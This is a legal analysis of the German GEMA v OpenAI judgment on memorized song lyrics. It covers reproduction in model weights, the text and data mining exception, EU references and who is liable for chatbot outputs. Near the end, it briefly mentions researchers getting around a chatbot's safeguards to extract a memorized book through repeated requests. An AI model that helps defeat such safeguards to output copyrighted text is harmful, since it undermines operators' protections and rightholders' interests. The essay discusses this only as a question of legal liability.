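The fixation must be physical, and a model meets that condition more easily than a singer's memory does because its weights are a file on a server. Anyone with access can copy the file to another server, and the model will compute the same probabilities there. According to Conventus Law, the same court noted in its later ruling against the music generator Suno that the parameters are stored on servers.

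The court held that data in the model's "specified" parameters, those it has after training, embody the nine lyrics (paragraph 182). It distinguished these from the "unspecific" parameters that a model has before training. OpenAI had objected that the parameters reflect only relationships and patterns learned from the training data as a whole. The court replied that fixation in mere probability values is still fixation (paragraph 183). It relied on the phrase "in any form" and on recital 5 of the directive, under which copyright should respond adequately to new forms of exploitation, and concluded that the law is neutral between technologies.

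The judges also used OpenAI's description of the technology against the company. OpenAI had said that statistical information from training merely enables the model to generate statistically likely sequences of tokens (paragraph 76). The judges repeated this almost word for word and added that it is enough if those sequences recognizably reproduce the lyrics (paragraph 183), so OpenAI's description would not help it on this point even if it were entirely correct.

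The model must also preserve the order of a lyric's words. Copyright does not protect single words, and under Infopaq an author's creativity lies in how the author selects, arranges and combines them (paragraph 162). A list of all the words in "Männer" would therefore not be a copy of the song. A model preserves the order by making each next word probable after the ones before it. The legal scholar Sesing-Wagenpfeil, whom the judges cite, describes this as a sufficiently strong predisposition towards a particular path, which captures the protected syntax of the work (paragraph 184). GEMA had similarly argued that the fragments in the model need no protection of their own, as long as the system later outputs them in the author's arrangement (paragraph 53).

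The reasoning looks circular because the judges inferred that the lyrics are fixed in the model from the ability to get them out. They wrote that the lyrics are reproducibly contained in the model and "thus" embodied in it (paragraph 186). Taken alone, that inference would also cover a program that prints every possible sequence of letters. Such a program can print "Über den Wolken", but it doesn't contain the song in any useful sense, because the user has to know the lyric already to pick it out. The judges' findings exclude such cases, since the lyrics had served as training data and people who supplied only a title got them back.

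Jakub Wyczik objects in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the ruling treats incidental memorization as infringement and stretches "reproduction" far beyond its intended scope. The ruling does extend the term to a new kind of object, but that a copy is incidental is a weak reason to exclude it. Article 5(1) of the InfoSoc Directive exempts certain temporary copies that are "transient or incidental", and these would not need an exemption if they were not reproductions under Article 2.

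### The comparison with MP3 and JPEG files

The judges supported their view of fixation by comparison with familiar file formats such as MP3. An MP3 encoder makes a sound recording much smaller by discarding the parts people can barely hear, but the resulting file is still a copy of the music (paragraph 183). For this the judges cited Copydan, an EU ruling on the levies that compensate rightholders for private copying onto phone memory cards. That ruling assumed that a music file is a copy, which hardly anyone would dispute. The comparison shows that a change of format and some loss of information do not rule out a reproduction.

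The judges compared a lyric stored in a model's parameters to a picture stored as a progressive JPEG. This format stores a coarse version of the whole picture first and then adds finer detail in several passes, so the data for any one corner are spread through the file. The judges took the comparison from the scholars Pesch and Böhme to show that breaking a lyric up into parameters does not prevent fixation (paragraph 184). Conventus Law reports that they used both comparisons again in the Suno case.

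A language model differs from both formats in ways that could matter. An MP3 file usually holds one recording, which a standard decoder turns into practically the same sound every time. A model carries traces of an enormous number of texts, needs a prompt to produce output, and may respond differently when given the same prompt again. Lemley and Cooper say that copyright law has not previously had to decide whether information that "might or might not" produce output resembling a work is itself a copy of the work.

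Training also loses information differently from MP3 encoding. An MP3 encoder removes a little from every part of a recording, whereas the studies of memorized books show that training retains hardly any of the wording of most texts and nearly all the wording of a few. Frosio calls the weights a lossy statistical compression of correlations in the data, and places them closer to facts and statistics than to an author's expression. That fairly describes what usually happens to a text in training, but he makes an exception for "pathological pockets of memorisation", and the court had found that these nine lyrics were memorized. The MP3 comparison therefore works for the lyrics but not for the training data as a whole.

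The need for a prompt is a more serious difference, since the user might be contributing part of the lyric. How much the user contributes can be expressed in numbers, because a compression program can use a language model's predictions. The program assigns short codes to tokens that the model expects and long codes to tokens that surprise it. The number of bits it needs for a text is about

bits = Σ log₂(1 / p(t)),

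where p(t) is the probability that the model gives to the correct token at position *t*, and the sum runs over the whole text.

A lyric of 200 tokens would occupy several thousand bits as an ordinary text file. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 0.99 once it has seen the title, the program needs only about 3 more bits to specify the exact wording. At 0.5 per token, a generous figure for an unseen text, it needs 200 bits. At 0.99, almost all the information that distinguishes this lyric from other possible texts is in the weights, and the prompt does little more than select it, as a track number selects a song on a CD. In OpenAI's riddle, the prompt itself determined every word, so the comparison with a CD would not hold.

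This calculation illustrates the argument but can't prove it for GPT-4 without the actual probabilities for the nine lyrics. It does explain why the judges could give so much weight to the simplicity of GEMA's questions.

### Randomness in the answers

Because decoding involves chance, even a well-memorized lyric may come out with different errors each time. No music player behaves like that.

GEMA answered by distinguishing the model, whose probabilities never vary for a given input, from the decoding step, where OpenAI adds the randomness (paragraphs 36 to 43). If decoding always took the most probable token, the chatbot would always give the same answer to the same prompt, and users can come close to this through the temperature setting (paragraph 39). GEMA added that the probabilities for memorized text are often near 100 percent, so the text is practically unavoidable even with randomness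 on, and the chatbot works like a database in this respect (paragraph 40).

GEMA's argument is the best reply to the objection that an MP3 decoder is reliable and a model is not. GEMA places the fault in the player, since a CD would still hold a copy of the music even if the player inserted random wrong notes.

But the weights may not contain a lyric as clean as the recording on the CD. In the example from *The Great Gatsby*, removing the randomness made the output repeatable but not accurate. Determinism also doesn't distinguish memorized texts from others. A model will compute the same probabilities every time for a song that came out after its training, and the resulting lyrics will be wrong. Memorization depends on the right words having high probabilities.

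OpenAI denied that decoding is a separate step. It also said that the parameters do not remain fixed after training, because it adjusts them repeatedly in later stages (paragraph 83). The second argument does little to disprove fixation, because each version of a model has definite weights while it is in use, and Article 2 covers temporary copies as well as permanent ones.

The judges asked only whether the model could generate recognizable versions of the lyrics, and did not decide who was right about decoding. Their test is closer to GEMA's fallback argument than to its claim of determinism. The fallback argument was that it must be enough if technical aids make the work perceptible "with a certain probability" (paragraph 53). TechnoLlama summarizes the court's holding in much the same terms, but the judges did not use that wording in their analysis of reproduction or specify a degree of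 probability.

The finding of fixation could therefore stand even if OpenAI persuaded the appeal court that decoding is an inseparable part of the model. OpenAI would do better to challenge the lack of a threshold for how readily a model must produce a text. The judges could leave that question open because the lyrics came out in reply to plain questions, but a court considering a rarer output would have to set a threshold.

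### Whether anyone must be able to locate the copy

OpenAI's main argument against fixation was that nobody can find the lyrics in the model. It accepted that the training texts had contributed to setting the parameters. But it said that with every earlier technology, one could objectively identify a specific set of data that embodied the work, even if the data were in fragments (paragraph 96). A hard disk, for instance, may scatter a text file over many places, but it holds a table of where the pieces are. OpenAI said that no parameter or group of parameters in its models represents a particular text.

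The JPEG comparison answers only part of this. The data in a JPEG file are scattered but all belong to one picture, whereas the same weights help to produce many texts. A closer parallel would be a folder of song lyrics that a program compresses together. If a phrase occurs in several songs, the program stores it once and refers back to it elsewhere. Removing one song's data may then damage the others, but the archive contains copies of all of them. Sharing data between works therefore does not in itself prevent the weights from containing copies. OpenAI could reply that such an archive has a list of contents and restores each song exactly, and that its models do neither.

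The judges held that the law doesn't require a separable data set, whether or not anyone could identify one (paragraphs 184 and 185). Supporters of such a requirement had relied on EU Court rulings, and the judges examined those that the scholars Leistner and Antoine cite. The central case is Levola Hengelo (2018), in which a company claimed copyright in the taste of a spreadable cheese. The EU Court said authorities must be able to identify protected subject matter clearly and precisely. It rejected the claim because taste depends on subjective and variable sensations. It repeated the sentence about clear identification in Cofemel, a 2019 case on clothing designs, and referred to it in Brompton, a 2020 case on a folding bicycle.

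The Munich judges read these rulings as addressing whether a work exists, and found nothing in them that narrows the concept of a copy. That reading is persuasive. The text of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Bochum" is in ordinary words and easy to identify, but it is hard to find inside GPT-4, and the cheese case does not address that problem.

The court was less convincing when it used Cofemel to support its own conclusion. It wrote that the fixation in the model is in any event an object that can be identified with sufficient precision and objectivity, but it didn't say which object it meant. If it meant the whole model, the standard is easy to meet, because GPT-4's weights are a definite set of numbers. GEMA had described the models themselves as the infringing copies (paragraph 50). If the court meant the lyric within the weights, it would have needed the kind of evidence it had just declared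 unnecessary.

Developers can use token probabilities to test whether a model has memorized a particular work, though not to list everything it has memorized. This weakens one possible defense of OpenAI's requirement, that it provides legal certainty because developers can't read the weights to see which songs are there.

The judges also left open exactly how memorization works. In their view, it makes no difference whether one calls it storing, copying or, as OpenAI preferred, parameters that reflect what the model has learned (paragraph 186). They had good reason to leave this open, since by their own account researchers do not fully understand what each layer of a neural network does (paragraph 18). If claimants had to explain the mechanism, they could hardly ever prove that a model contained a copy, even if it reliably produced their texts.

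In paragraph 186, the court's criterion is whether the lyric can be reproduced from the model, which MediaLaws's *GEMA v OpenAI: AI Memorisation Reconsidered* considers analytically coherent. Some critics think the judges relied on a metaphor. The article presents the view of Larroyed, who argued in 2025 that a model contains no stable and identifiable copy, only the result of statistical processes, and that the image of a file inside the machine misleads lawyers. This is a fair warning against loose talk of storage, but the court's criterion does not depend on that image. TechnoLlama is also uneasy about the word "storage" but accepts that a reproduction took place. German scholars have also accepted the result in part, and Förster (2026) names Hofmann as an example in lecture slides on the case.

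Without an account of the mechanism, though, a court must rely on indirect signs to tell whether the model memorized a lyric or pieced it together, such as the length of the match and how little of the lyric the prompt contained.

### Making the lyrics perceptible

The second part of the test, perceptibility, was easier to satisfy because indirect perception is enough. A phone makes the music on its memory card audible. Similarly, a few simple prompts were enough for the chatbot to display the lyrics on a device's screen (paragraphs 188 and 189). GEMA had listed the decoding software as another technical aid to perception (paragraph 54).

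Section 16(2) of the German Copyright Act says that reproduction also includes transferring a work to devices for the repeatable playback of images or sounds. OpenAI argued that this requires a procedure for repeatable playback, defined together with the fixation, and that a model has no such procedure for the lyrics (paragraph 96). A vinyl record has one because its groove is made for a needle, whereas a chatbot user has to think of a prompt and may get a different answer next time.

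The judges rejected repeatability as a separate condition. According to the legislative materials, parliament introduced section 16(2) in 1965 merely to clarify that records, tapes and films fall under the reproduction right. The judges saw no sense in restricting the law through a provision meant to open it to new technology, and Article 2 of the directive contains no such condition either (paragraph 190). The wording of section 16(2) supports them, because "also" makes it an addition to the general rule in section 16(1). In addition, section 16(2) deals with images and sounds, while this case concerned written text.

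In any event, the judges thought that GEMA had shown repeatability with its additional chats about all nine songs. These chats show that the output was not a one-off, but not that the lyrics came out every time. If repeatability were a condition, the judges would be applying a looser standard than the one a record player meets.

The court then went further than the case required, writing that a work can be reproduced even if it is difficult to perceive. That difficulty may mean that the work is not available to the public, but the reproduction right doesn't depend on public availability. The court followed Pesch and Böhme in holding that a copy exists even if making it perceptible takes special knowledge, such as full access to the model's parameters. It acknowledged that Raue disagrees in the commentary by Dreier and Schulze, a standard work on German copyright law (paragraph 189).

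This disagreement matters when a provider blocks a lyric. TechnoLlama reports that soon after the judgment, ChatGPT refused a request for "Über den Wolken", citing copyright. If such a refusal worked perfectly for ordinary users, but the provider's engineers could switch it off and obtain the lyric, the weights would still hold a copy on the court's view, just as a manuscript in a locked safe is still a copy. On the view that the judges attribute to Raue, the lyric in the weights would not count as a copy, because only people with full access to the parameters could make it perceptible.

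The court's position is easier to reconcile with the broad wording of Article 2, but "full access" must be read carefully. Researchers who measure the probability of a known lyric may prove that the model has memorized it, but they see only the text they supplied. To make the lyric perceptible from the weights, they have to extract it with a prompt that doesn't already contain it. Some memorized passages have such a low probability that nobody could extract them in practice, even with every filter removed, and the court does not say in paragraph 189 whether the weights contain a copy of those passages.

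## Why the text and data mining exception did not cover the copy in the model

OpenAI argued that the text and data mining exception, in section 44b of the German Copyright Act and Article 4 of the DSM Directive, would allow any copies of the lyrics in its models, even if they were made without permission. LG München I agreed that the exception applies to AI training, but held that it does not cover a work that remains in the trained model (paragraph 193).

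### What the exception allows

Suppose a researcher wants to know how often German pop lyrics rhyme "Herz" (heart) with "Schmerz" (pain). She downloads 10,000 lyrics, converts them into plain text and runs a program that counts the rhymes. Anyone may use the count, because it is information about the songs and no songwriter owns it. But the 10,000 text files are copies, and without an exception she would need permission for each one. Article 4 allows these copies if she had lawful access to the lyrics, made the copies for text and data mining, and keeps them no longer than the mining requires. It does not apply to lyrics whose rightholders have opted out.

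Songwriters receive no payment for such files, which the judges described as giving only a "technical" enjoyment of the work (paragraph 195). A program processes them, and nobody reads them instead of buying a songbook. German law also lets people copy music for their own use, but it makes the manufacturers of phones and memory cards pay a levy because those copies can replace purchases.

### Where analysis ends

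Legal scholars disagree about whether the exception covers AI training (paragraph 196). The judges agreed with OpenAI that it does. In their view, the European Commission's 2018 communication "Artificial Intelligence for Europe" showed that EU lawmakers knew about AI training. They added that the exception would apply even if lawmakers had not known, because the directive aims to promote new technologies and remain suitable for future ones (paragraph 197). The official explanation of the German provision also mentions machine learning as a basic technology for AI (paragraph 199). Developers can therefore rely on the exception when they copy texts into a training corpus, although GEMA had not sued over those copies (paragraph 200).

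The judges also accepted that a model may learn syntax rules, common terms and connections of meaning from its training texts, and even features of expression such as word choice and repetition. They treated all of this as information that developers may transfer into the model's weights (paragraph 202). For example, a model that learns from "Atemlos" and thousands of other songs that a chorus tends to repeat its opening line has only analysed them. The judges held that the process is no longer mere text and data mining if the model retains the complete lyric (paragraph 203).

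The judges relied mainly on the wording of the exception. Article 4 covers reproductions made "for the purposes of" mining, and section 44b likewise requires the copy to be necessary for the mining (paragraph 206). The text files in the rhyme example meet this condition because the program cannot count rhymes without them. If the program also wrote the full text of one song into its results, that copy would contribute nothing to the count. The judges viewed the lyrics in OpenAI's models the same way, because those copies serve no further analysis (paragraph 211).

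OpenAI had said that its models are not designed to regenerate training data. The judges concluded from this that the copies in the models were unintentional and so could not have been made for text and data mining. They added that intentional copies would not have served that purpose either.

The time limit in Article 4 also supports the judges' conclusion, though they did not rely on it. Copies may be kept only as long as mining requires. GEMA had argued that the exception cannot justify a permanent copy (paragraph 55), and OpenAI replied that any copy would last only as long as the model remained in operation (paragraph 99). But a model goes into operation after training, so OpenAI's reply works only if answering users' questions also counts as mining.

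The judges' argument from the exception's purpose is less straightforward. They said that the exception is based on the assumption that mining does not affect authors' interests, and that this assumption fails here because copies in the model infringe the author's exclusive right (paragraph 205). But the files in a training corpus also fall under that right, which is why they need an exception. The argument makes more sense if it concerns who can enjoy the work, since millions of people could ask ChatGPT for the lyrics of "Männer" but have no access to a copy on a researcher's hard disk.

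In that form, however, the argument depends on what the chatbot outputs. If a filter always blocked a memorized lyric, the copy in the weights would harm the songwriter no more than a text file in the corpus does. Under the argument from wording, the exception would still not cover the copy, because the copy would serve no analysis.

### No extension by analogy

German courts can apply a rule by analogy to a case it doesn't mention if lawmakers left the gap unintentionally and the interests at stake are comparable to those in the cases the rule covers. The judges were prepared to assume that the gap was unintentional, since lawmakers might not have known that models memorize texts, but found the interests too different (paragraph 208).

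The existing exception allows copies that do no harm, and the directive's preamble describes the harm to rightholders as "minimal". Authors are less able to exploit a lyric that anyone can retrieve from a model. Because the exception provides no payment, extending it by analogy to the copy in the model would have left songwriters with neither control nor compensation. The judges also considered that developers create the risk of memorization, and that such an extension would have shifted all of that risk to the rightholders.

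This last point is persuasive when comparing a developer with a songwriter, because only the developer can choose the training data, remove duplicates and test the finished model. But it doesn't settle whether lawmakers wanted developers to bear a risk that they cannot eliminate.

### Copies that training cannot avoid

OpenAI's best argument is that if training sometimes leaves copies in the model and no developer can reliably prevent it, permission to train has to include those copies. The judges conceded that lawmakers created the exception partly because they knew developers train AI on huge quantities of text. If the exception did not cover the copies, developers who were allowed to start training could be infringers by the time they finished. OpenAI said this would defeat the directive's aim of enabling new applications and technologies (paragraph 99).

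OpenAI also compared training to reading. Copyright doesn't restrict reading a book, and people sometimes remember passages without trying to. On this view, a memorized lyric is a by-product of analysis that the law permits.

The judges cited a ruling that gives this argument some support. In it, the EU's Court of Justice held that an exception must allow the use of new technologies while keeping a fair balance between rightholders and users (paragraph 198). A right to train would hardly achieve that if every large model still led to liability.

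Still, reading permission for an activity as permission for all its by-products needs a basis in the text. Article 5(1) of the InfoSoc Directive exempts one kind of by-product, temporary copies, but only if they form an essential part of a technical process and have no independent economic significance. Weights that a company runs for years as a commercial service would be unlikely to meet those conditions, and Article 4, the text and data mining exception, contains no similar rule for copies that mining leaves behind.

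The Munich judges replied to OpenAI that if the state of the art cannot prevent memorization, the exception does not cover training models on copyrighted data (paragraph 209). Taken literally, this would remove the exception for all training, including training on the many works that a model never memorizes. That would be hard to reconcile with the judges' earlier statement that the exception applies to training.

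The condition in that sentence may also have been met already. The parties did not dispute that researchers have found no complete way to stop models from generating training text (paragraph 25). OpenAI said it could neither rule out such output nor make a trained model unlearn a particular text (paragraph 84). GEMA thought OpenAI could do more, and suggested effectively removing duplicates from the training corpus or obtaining licenses (paragraph 70).

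On a narrower reading, which fits the rest of the judgment better, developers may copy works into a corpus and analyse them, but they are liable for any work that stays in the model, even if they could not have prevented it. The exception would remain useful because models memorize little of most works. Developers would still face some legal risk, since they cannot know before training exactly which texts a model will memorize.

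The strength of the criticism that followed depends on which reading is right. Förster asks in his April 2026 lecture slides whether the judgment amounts to a de facto ban on language models, because nobody could license all the data they use. On the literal reading, that fairly describes the effect on models trained on protected works without licenses. On the narrower reading, developers need licenses only for what their models memorize, which is a heavy burden but far from a ban.

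Förster also sees a conflict with the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose AI models to respect opt-outs from the mining exception. This duty presupposes that providers may train on works whose owners haven't opted out. Again, only the literal reading of paragraph 209 clearly contradicts that assumption.

Peukert, another critic Förster names, denies that the model contains a copy. If he is right, OpenAI doesn't need an exception for the model.

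The judges acknowledged a debate about creating a new exception that would allow such training in return for payment, but said current law contains no such exception. Förster lists collective payment among the possible solutions, which would suit GEMA's stated aim of securing fair pay for authors. But the *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, a 2026 paper on the pending EU case, warns that a rash decision could push Europe towards a licensing economy. In that scenario, multinationals from outside Europe would sell AI as a service, and questions about creators' consent and the distribution of revenue would remain unresolved.

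### The opt-out that nobody had to decide

The parties had argued about whether GEMA had validly opted out. A rightholder must opt out in machine-readable form for works available online. GEMA changed its contracts with members in May 2022 so that it could reserve their rights, and it published a reservation on its website (paragraph 7). OpenAI objected that GEMA lacked the authority to make this reservation. It also said that the reservation was not machine-readable and had only appeared in 2024 in the site's imprint, the page identifying its operator (paragraph 100).

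OpenAI said it had respected robots.txt, a file in which website owners can tell automated crawlers which pages to leave alone. It said the lyrics came from sites that either had no such file or did not use it to block the crawler of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web data (paragraph 86). GEMA responded that robots.txt works by web address and cannot reserve rights in a particular work (paragraph 56). This is a problem for songwriters because a famous lyric may appear on hundreds of sites they don't control.

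The judges did not need to resolve the questions about opt-outs, because an opt-out removes a work from the exception, and they had already decided that the exception never covered the copies in the models. A songwriter who has never opted out can therefore sue over a memorized lyric on the same basis as GEMA.

If the Munich Higher Regional Court extends the exception to memorized copies on appeal, GEMA will need a valid and timely opt-out to win on the copies in the models. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, Advocate General Szpunar has since accepted robots.txt as a suitable opt-out method in the pending EU case, but he thinks a reservation in a site's terms of use may also be enough if current crawlers can reliably understand it. His view might help GEMA defend the form of its opt-out, but it does not address the objections about GEMA's authority and timing.

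### Research, incidental use and consent

OpenAI also relied on a separate exception for research organisations, section 60d of the German Act. Rightholders can't opt out of that exception, so it would have helped OpenAI avoid the dispute about reservations. OpenAI said that its parent company had been a non-profit since its founding and carried out scientific research (paragraph 75). It argued that the whole group therefore qualified, despite the commercial aims of its subsidiaries (paragraph 99).

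The judges agreed that making a profit does not automatically disqualify an organisation. But an organisation with commercial aims must either reinvest all its profits in research or act under a state-recognised mandate in the public interest. OpenAI had not claimed to do either (paragraph 213).

OpenAI also relied on section 57, which permits the use of a work as an insignificant accessory to the main subject, such as a poster that happens to hang behind an actor in a film. OpenAI argued that the lyrics were incidental and dispensable within its training data as a whole (paragraph 101). The judges replied that the rule applies only if there is a main work, and that OpenAI had not explained why a training dataset should count as one (paragraph 215).

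Wyczik finds a weakness here that OpenAI could use on appeal. The underlying provision of the InfoSoc Directive allows the incidental inclusion of a work "in other material", and the French and German versions use similarly broad terms. If that material need not be a work, a model might qualify. He adds that memorization is unintentional and rare, and that a model's main function is to generalize.

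His reading of the directive is sound, but it may not help OpenAI. The company had argued that the lyrics were incidental to the training dataset, so it would now have to argue that they are incidental to the model. A poster in a film is incidental because the audience came to see something else. OpenAI would also have to explain how a lyric can be incidental when a user asks for it by name and receives it as the answer.

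OpenAI's last defense was that the rightholders had consented by letting the lyrics appear online without technical protection. German law recognises a limited form of implied consent, which the Federal Court of Justice developed in a 2010 case on thumbnails in image searches. The court reasoned that people who make pictures freely available online must expect the usual uses. OpenAI argued that collecting web data to develop language models had been a usual use since 2018 (paragraph 109). GEMA said that neither the public nor rightholders knew of such models before ChatGPT launched in November 2022 (paragraph 47).

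OpenAI had to prove that the lyrics had been freely available with the rightholders' approval, and the parties disagreed about this (paragraph 218). In any case, the judges did not regard AI training as a use that rightholders must expect, especially when it leaves copies in the model. OpenAI had itself called the output of training data a "rare bug" that it was working to fix, and the judges reasoned that rightholders can hardly be taken to consent to a defect that the developer considers undesirable (paragraph 219). OpenAI's statement about the models' design had similarly counted against it under the mining exception.

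The judges also thought that implied consent would undermine section 44b, because the exception's limits would mean little if publishing a text online already permitted every kind of training copy. Förster notes that Apel and Kleinert (2026) caution against generalizing the findings on consent. The outcome could differ for a text that its author had demonstrably posted without restriction after AI training had become common knowledge.

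### The refused reference and Like Company v Google

The judges turned down GEMA's request for a reference to the EU's Court of Justice. They said the Court had already explained the rights of reproduction and making available to the public many times. They also saw no need for guidance on the mining exception, because the case so clearly fell outside it (paragraph 311).

That second reason is weak. The judges had acknowledged that scholars disagree about whether Article 4 covers a copy left behind by training (paragraph 166). They were free to decide this question of interpretation themselves, but they can hardly have thought the answer was beyond dispute.

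GEMA also argued that the Hungarian reference, Like Company v Google (C-250/25), described the facts imprecisely, particularly the technology. The judges trusted the EU Court to identify the core of the problem anyway (paragraph 312). Developments so far support GEMA's criticism.

Like Company, which operates Hungarian web portals, sued Google over the chatbot Gemini's use of its articles, relying on the right that EU law gives press publishers over online uses of their publications. The Budapest court referred four questions, two on training and two on the chatbot's answers. One of the training questions is whether Article 4, which also applies to song lyrics, covers the copying.

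According to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*, the publisher Like Company argues that training falls outside the exception because it causes economic harm and does not serve scientific research. The research argument looks mistaken, since Article 4 is open to commercial users and a different article covers research organisations. The economic harm argument is closer to the Munich judges' reasoning.

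Several commentators doubted early on that the case would settle much about training. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* called the link between the text and data mining question and the facts "spurious at best". The European Copyright Society's comment described the facts in the reference as unclear and urged the Court to be cautious. A Verfassungsblog post from July 2025 predicted that the Court could avoid deciding whether a model is itself a copy.

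Szpunar's advice to reject the training questions as hypothetical supports the same conclusion. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026) gives two reasons for it: the lack of evidence that Google trained on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use" of a press publication. A reference from Munich would have had neither problem, because OpenAI admitted training on the lyrics and GEMA was enforcing ordinary copyright, which is not limited to online uses.

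Szpunar nevertheless gave his view on training for completeness. He considers that the mining exception generally permits the use of protected works to train language models. According to Cornelißen, he adds that developers must respect machine-readable opt-outs and have lawful access to the works, which rules out using obvious piracy sites or bypassing technical protection.

Szpunar also concludes that the "three-step test" does not require a narrower reading of the exception. This test limits copyright exceptions to special cases that neither conflict with the normal exploitation of a work nor unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. His conclusion helps OpenAI because the Munich judges relied heavily on harm to exploitation. GEMA can reply that the judges also accepted that the exception covers training in general, and objected only to the copy that remained afterwards.

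Szpunar discusses the trained model in the part of the opinion that he advises the Court to leave aside, and the Court's press release does not mention memorized copies. He wants the Court to decide the part about articles that Gemini retrieves from the web while answering a question, whereas ChatGPT produced GEMA's lyrics without a web search.

The opinion does not bind the Court, and Cornelißen reported on 4 November that the judgment had no date yet. If the Court declines to answer the training questions, the Munich Higher Regional Court will have to interpret Article 4 itself or make the reference that GEMA asked for in 2025.

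## The court's separate finding on the chatbot's outputs

GEMA also sued over the chatbot's answers, and LG München I upheld that claim in paragraphs 234 to 292. The second part of its order forbids OpenAI from outputting the nine lyrics, in whole, in part or in altered form, through a chatbot without GEMA's consent.

The judges found that OpenAI had infringed two rights. When ChatGPT displayed a lyric, it created copies in the working memory of the user's device and in the chat history, which OpenAI keeps on cloud servers (paragraph 274). OpenAI also infringed the separate exclusive right to make the lyrics available to the public under Article 3 of the InfoSoc Directive.

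An answer saved in the chat history is much easier to accept as a copy than anything in the weights, because it is ordinary text that registered users can reopen later (paragraph 10). The parties argued instead about whether the answers still contained the songwriters' work and who had copied it.

### Partly invented answers

The chatbot had altered all nine lyrics, and OpenAI argued that altered versions do not infringe if they differ enough from the original (paragraph 104). The judges asked whether original elements of the lyric, those expressing the writer's creative choices, remained recognizable in the answer (paragraph 243). They did not compare the overall impression of the two texts. Adding invented lines around a copied verse therefore does not prevent infringement.

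Recognizability is a better test for the chatbot's outputs than for memorization, because copyright protects a lyric's original elements against copying, and the legal question is whether the answer contains them.

The chatbot had reproduced so much of five songs, including "Atemlos" and "Bochum", that the judges had no doubts (paragraph 244). They examined the other four songs individually.

The answer about "36 Grad" reproduced the 25-word chorus exactly. The judges considered the chorus original enough to be protected on its own, citing its paired rhymes, repeated opening, treatment of summer heat as a pleasure and reversal of the stock phrase that life is hard (paragraph 246). When GEMA's lawyers then asked for the first verse, the chatbot invented one. OpenAI wanted each answer assessed separately, but the judges treated the two as one output and held that the invented verse did not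 make the chorus unrecognizable (paragraph 247). OpenAI would have gained little from separate assessment, since the first answer on its own was an exact copy of the chorus.

The match for "Männer" was the shortest, at four lines and 15 words, four of which are the title word. The judges found originality in the parallel structure and in the tension between men's outward strength and inner fragility (paragraph 249). This is the most doubtful of the nine findings, because each line is a plain statement about men. TechnoLlama calls the outputs "decidedly underwhelming" and suggests that courts elsewhere may not consider such short passages substantial. The judges' approach is still consistent with EU law, under which even an eleven-word extract can be protected.

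"Über den Wolken" and "Es schneit" were easier cases. The chatbot's answer for "Über den Wolken" contained a whole verse and the chorus. Its answer for "Es schneit" repeated the chorus three times, with changed punctuation and one word spelled three different ways (paragraph 256).

### Whether the chatbot wrote the lyrics independently

A person who writes the same words as an earlier author without drawing on the earlier work does not infringe copyright. German lawyers call such a coincidence a double creation. OpenAI argued that machine generation is an independent and original process of its own kind, which courts should not judge by the standards for human double creations (paragraphs 103 and 237). Google made a similar argument in Like Company v Google, where it told the EU Court that chatbots generate new text rather than retrieve stored articles, according to Courthouse News.

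The judges answered that the models had been trained on the lyrics, contained copies of them and output them in response to simple prompts (paragraph 238). The training and the outputs are enough to show that the chatbot's texts were not independent of the lyrics, even though it generated them word by word.

Chance is a slightly better explanation for short passages than for long ones. Suppose that a model always guesses the title word in "Männer" correctly and that the other eleven words take up 16 tokens. At a probability of 0.5 per token, the model would get all 16 right about once in 65,000 attempts. That is far more likely than a chance match with a whole verse of "Über den Wolken", but chance is still a poor explanation when OpenAI admits that it trained the model on the song.

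### Who makes the copy

OpenAI argued that only the user makes the copy, because the prompt determines the content of the answer and starts the process (paragraph 106). German courts have accepted this kind of argument for internet radio recorders. Although the service supplies the recording equipment, the user chooses the broadcast and counts as the maker of the recording.

German law applies criminal-law rules to decide who is responsible for a reproduction, and the main offender is whoever controls the act (paragraphs 276 and 277). The judges held that OpenAI had this control because it ran the models, had trained them on the lyrics, and was responsible for their architecture and for the memorization, while the user's simple prompts merely triggered the copying. They added that the models are not recording devices and that, unlike a sales platform hosting other people's offers, OpenAI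 shapes the content itself (paragraph 278).

The difference from a radio recorder is better explained by where the words come from than by the simplicity of the prompts, since choosing a broadcast is simple too. A student who photocopies a songbook supplies the songbook, whereas GEMA's lawyers supplied only a song's title and got the lyrics from a model that OpenAI had trained.

Andres Guadamuz, writing on TechnoLlama, strongly disagrees with holding OpenAI responsible but does not explain why. One argument for his view is that the user asks for a particular lyric and wants a copy of it, whereas OpenAI says it does not know what the chatbot will generate until it has done so (paragraph 81). The user's intent may be a reason to hold the user responsible as well, but it is a weaker reason to excuse OpenAI, which supplied the text and earns money from the service.

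The judges allowed for an exception that could help OpenAI in other cases. They said that an operator could lose control to the user if the user provoked the output (paragraph 277), but they did not define provocation. The clearest example is OpenAI's riddle, which dictated the answer. A harder case is a user who gets around a chatbot's safeguards and then retrieves a memorized text through hundreds of requests, as researchers did with *Harry Potter* and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It is harder because the text still comes from the model's weights, even though the user worked hard to defeat the operator's precautions.

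When a user defeats safeguards to obtain lyrics, responsibility depends on what counts as provoking the output. The operator remains responsible if provocation means only supplying the words, but the user may be the one who makes the copy if it also covers defeating safeguards. The judgment supports both readings, because it relies on OpenAI's responsibility for the memorized content and also on how easily GEMA's lawyers obtained it.

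Users can still be liable for what they do with an answer. CMS warns that anyone who publishes chatbot output without checking it may face claims for an injunction or damages, even if a simple prompt produced the text.

### Making the lyrics available to the public

A company makes a work available to the public if it lets a fairly large and indeterminate number of people access it when and where they choose. The work is available even if nobody accesses it. For example, a songbook on an open website is available from the moment it is uploaded.

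OpenAI objected that it held no version of the lyrics ready for retrieval, and that the answers did not contain the lyrics in their actual form (paragraph 105). The judges replied that this right concerns the use of works in non-physical form, so it doesn't require a stored copy. The text users receive also doesn't have to match a text the operator holds ready, as long as the lyric is recognizable (paragraph 262).

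The judges had little difficulty with the other conditions. Anyone with an internet connection could use ChatGPT, even without registering (paragraph 268). Although each answer goes to one person, the number of people who can obtain the same work one after another also counts (paragraph 267).

EU law also requires a "new public", meaning people the rightholder did not have in mind when permitting the original publication, unless the operator uses a different technical means from the original one. The court held that a lyric lawfully published online still reaches a new public when somebody puts it on another website without permission, and that this applies all the more to a language model (paragraph 270).

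Guadamuz complains that anyone can use a search engine to find the full lyrics on many websites. This availability may reduce the harm the chatbot causes, but the judges rejected it as a defense because one unlicensed use does not legally permit another (paragraph 228).

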